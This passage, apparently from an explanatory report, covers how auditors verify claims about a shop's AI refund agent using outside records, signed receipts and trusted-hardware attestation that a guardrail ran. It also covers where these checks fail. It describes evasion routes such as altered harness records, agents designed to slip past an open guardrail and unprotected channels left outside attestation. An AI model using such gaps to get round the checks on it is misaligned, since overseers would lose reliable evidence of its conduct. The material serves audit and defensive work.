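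With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. In a separate test, a language model that read only the harness's record flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. Another model flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones. The researchers kept the outside record themselves, on coding tasks, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work inside a company that wanted to interfere.

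The shop already deals with outsiders who keep records: the payment company, the model developer and the guardrail vendor. To use those records, the auditor first has to restate the shop's claim so that the records can show whether it is true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) asks for four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For example, "The guardrail was on" might become "from 1 to 31 March, version 3 of the guardrail checked every customer message before the main model received it".

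Suppose the developer's records show 10,000 customer messages in March, and the vendor's records show checks on only 9,700 of them. If the vendor's records are complete, 300 messages reached the model unchecked, and the claim that every message is checked is false. If the vendor lost a day's records, the auditor cannot decide whether the claim holds for that day and reports the loss as a separate finding. The auditor should match individual messages, because the totals could be equal even if one message was never checked and another was recorded twice.

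One clear violation is enough to disprove such a claim. To support it, the auditor needs outside records that would have revealed any violation, and Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures from the shop cannot replace those records. The proof assumes that whoever keeps the outside records is accurate and beyond the shop's control. Even then, a record can leave doubt about who acted. If employees share the agent's email account, one of them may have sent an email that is missing from the agent's log, so the agent should have its own account.

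*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a way to make second records routine. Every service an agent contacts would sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. For the refund agent, this would work only if the payment company agreed to issue receipts.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Attestation addresses a different weakness, which is that the shop could run one program and claim to run another. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that isolates a program even from the machine's owner and can sign statements about it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that a stated guardrail ran before an agent answered:

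1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail and its settings inside a wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the wrapper as it loads. The developer adds the agent's private prompts afterwards, so they stay secret.
3. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the question and answer.
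4. The user computes the expected hashes from the published code and the conversation, compares them with the statement, and checks the signature with the cloud provider's public key.

The researchers tried changing the guardrail's code, the signed statement and the answer, and the check caught every attempt.

The protected environment adds moderate delay and expense. Answers and guardrail checks ran 25% to 38% slower inside it, and each signed statement took about 0.1 seconds to produce and 0.005 seconds to check. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, or 18.5 times as much, but that is only about $140 a month for a single server. A company that ran its own model would also need to attest the graphics processor, and *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds to attest it and the main processor together.

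In the test set-up, one of the two guardrails, LlamaGuard3, ran at an outside service that the wrapper called over the internet. The proof therefore showed that the wrapper had requested LlamaGuard3's verdict, but not which model the service used to produce it. A company can close this gap by running the guardrail's model in protected hardware too. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployment in which attestation covers the machine's software image, its permitted configuration and its startup commands, and the model server starts only after the graphics processor passes a check.

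Cryptography alone might eventually prove which model answered without revealing its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets a target for how rarely an honest service should fail to produce a proof: at most once in about a million answers. But Ghanem and Al-Bander judge that such proofs are not yet ready for the largest models.

Users can compute the expected hash only if the guardrail's code is public, but the shop's vendor keeps that code private. *Attestable Audits* (2025) partly solves this by running the tests themselves in trusted hardware, so that the auditor never sees the product and the vendor never sees the test data. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an auditing agent with published code runs in such hardware and queries a company's private data. With both methods, the auditor still has to trust the hardware's maker.

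### What the proof leaves open

A guardrail can run exactly as stated and still fail. In tests by Jin and colleagues, LlamaGuard3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and a valid proof that the guardrail ran could accompany everything it missed. A dishonest developer can also study an open guardrail and design an agent whose bad answers get past it. The researchers therefore warn against advertising their proof as evidence of safety. The general reason, according to *AI Identity* (2026), is that trusted hardware will run whatever code it receives, exactly as written.

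The guardrail may also have poor settings. *KNOX* (2026) signs a policy together with the inputs that produced it, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive one. This proves which policy applied, but that policy may have been too lax from the start. Attestation would also have missed the problem with the package that lost most of its rules, because its name, version and code were all as stated. An auditor can catch this kind of failure by deliberately triggering the guardrail. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an account of silent failures in one working agent system, describes a rule that every new safeguard must react to a deliberate violation before anyone relies on it. In the shop, the auditor would use each channel to send a message that the guardrail must block, then look for the block in both the vendor's and the shop's records.

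The last gap is coverage. The shop could attest the guardrail on web chat and produce a valid proof for every chat while leaving email unprotected. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. They cite a verification company that had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, the reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. Such a reading could be correctly hashed, signed and attested, but it would be evidence about only the first part of the page.

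The payment company's list shows payments made by any route, so the auditor of the refund agent can use it to find payments that no proof covers. Before the repair, the list would have included the forgotten goodwill tool's payments above $50, which had no matching approvals.
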